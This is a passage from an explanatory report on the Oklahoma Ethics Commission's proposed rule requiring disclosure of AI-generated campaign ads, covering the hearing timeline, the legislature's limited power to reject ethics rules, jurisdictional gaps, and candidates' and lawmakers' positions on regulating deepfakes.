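On 10 September the commission discussed the constitutional questions and its likely approach, which Ramos (2026) described as a move toward disclosure in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging*. Two months later the commission proposed a package of rule changes, including a new rule "limiting the use of 'synthetic media' in politics" (Ramos, 2026, *Oklahoma Ethics Commission sets public hearing date for proposed rules changes*).

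The proposal appears to be a disclosure rule rather than a ban. Focal News reported on 4 December that candidates, their supporters and political committees would have to disclose when they used AI to create campaign ads. The unsigned article is a weak source, as it says Oklahoma would join a "small but growing number" of states when 31 already had such laws. But its description of the proposal fits the commission's discussions since June. It doesn't give the label's wording or specify a penalty. The state constitution lets the commission attach civil penalties to its rules, and the Tulsa Flyer adds that violations of ethics rules can also bring criminal penalties.

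The Oklahoma Ethics Commission set a public hearing on its 2027 amendments for 10 a.m. on 3 December at the Capitol and promised to publish the drafts at least five days earlier, according to its *Rules/Laws*. At that meeting Weintraub, by then vice chair, presented a separate proposal for a code of conduct for elected officials (Ramos, 2026, *Oklahoma Ethics Commission considers new code of conduct for public officials*). There is no report that commissioners adopted the AI rule that day. Focal News wrote that they had begun considering it and had not scheduled a final vote.

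### How the rule could take effect

If the commission adopts the rule, it must send the text to the governor and both chambers on the second day of the session, 2 February 2027. The commission therefore has about two months to settle the wording. Bruce Boone warned in August that some commissioners might want a stricter rule than others and that "we may not get agreement".

The rule doesn't need the legislature's approval and takes effect unless lawmakers reject it. According to the Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *FY 2027 Budget Performance Review* (2026), the constitutional procedure lets lawmakers reject an ethics rule only by passing a joint resolution through both chambers, and the governor can veto that resolution. KGOU's statement in June that lawmakers could amend the rules before approving them is therefore misleading, as is the Tulsa Flyer's statement that ethics rules require lawmakers'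 buy-in.

Maynard's bills died because the Senate never scheduled a vote on them, but an ethics rule would take effect if legislators did nothing. To stop it, reluctant Senate leaders would need a majority in both chambers to vote openly against labeling deepfakes, and probably a governor willing to let that vote stand.

The legislature has more power once a rule is in effect, because it can then modify or repeal it, according to slides published by the Oklahoma Senate. In May 2026 the Oklahoma Ethics Commission considered withdrawing two newly adopted rules that it had already sent to the legislature, according to the slides in its *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026).

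An ethics rule would still leave gaps. The commission's constitutional authority covers campaigns for state office and ballot measures, and the conduct of state officers and employees. A deepfake of a U.S. Senate candidate would fall outside that authority, and local races come under separate statutes. Mailers about an officeholder who isn't running might not count as campaign material. Bruce Boone acknowledged that lawmakers would have to address parts of the problem by statute.

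### The election and the 2027 session

Drummond and Mazzei met in the Republican runoff on 25 August. The winner faced Cyndi Munson, the House Democratic leader, and three independents in November. Stitt's successor takes office in January 2027, in time to receive any rule the commission adopts and to veto a resolution against it.

The two runoff candidates differed on AI. In a debate, Drummond promised legislation that "bans the manipulation of AI" and said voters needed to see "the authentic person on the stage". A ban that broad would probably face the same objections that defeated Hawaii's law. It might also cover flattering fakes, such as an outside group might make for a candidate it supported. Mazzei said only that people must deal with AI "appropriately and respectfully" and stick to the facts, without committing to a specific policy.

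Rep. Jim Olsen, the Republican who chaired the House elections committee, favored starting with disclosure and adding a ban later. He expected a court challenge but did not think lawmakers should wait for a ruling before acting. "It's our job to legislate," he said. Hays and Maynard also planned to bring back AI bills. KGOU doubted there would be enough political will, because the lawmakers who must act are "actively benefiting from AI ads". That motive is plausible, although the best-documented ads of 2026 concerned the governor's race, not legislative seats.

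Julia Kirt, the Senate's Democratic leader, was more worried about enforcement. She said her caucus generally supported stronger rules but feared that lawmakers would add them without giving the commission the capacity to investigate violations. In August, commission staff were planning to use AI to flag high-risk transactions in campaign finance reports, with a compliance officer checking the results. That might free some staff time, but someone would still have to watch the ads and identify fabricated scenes.
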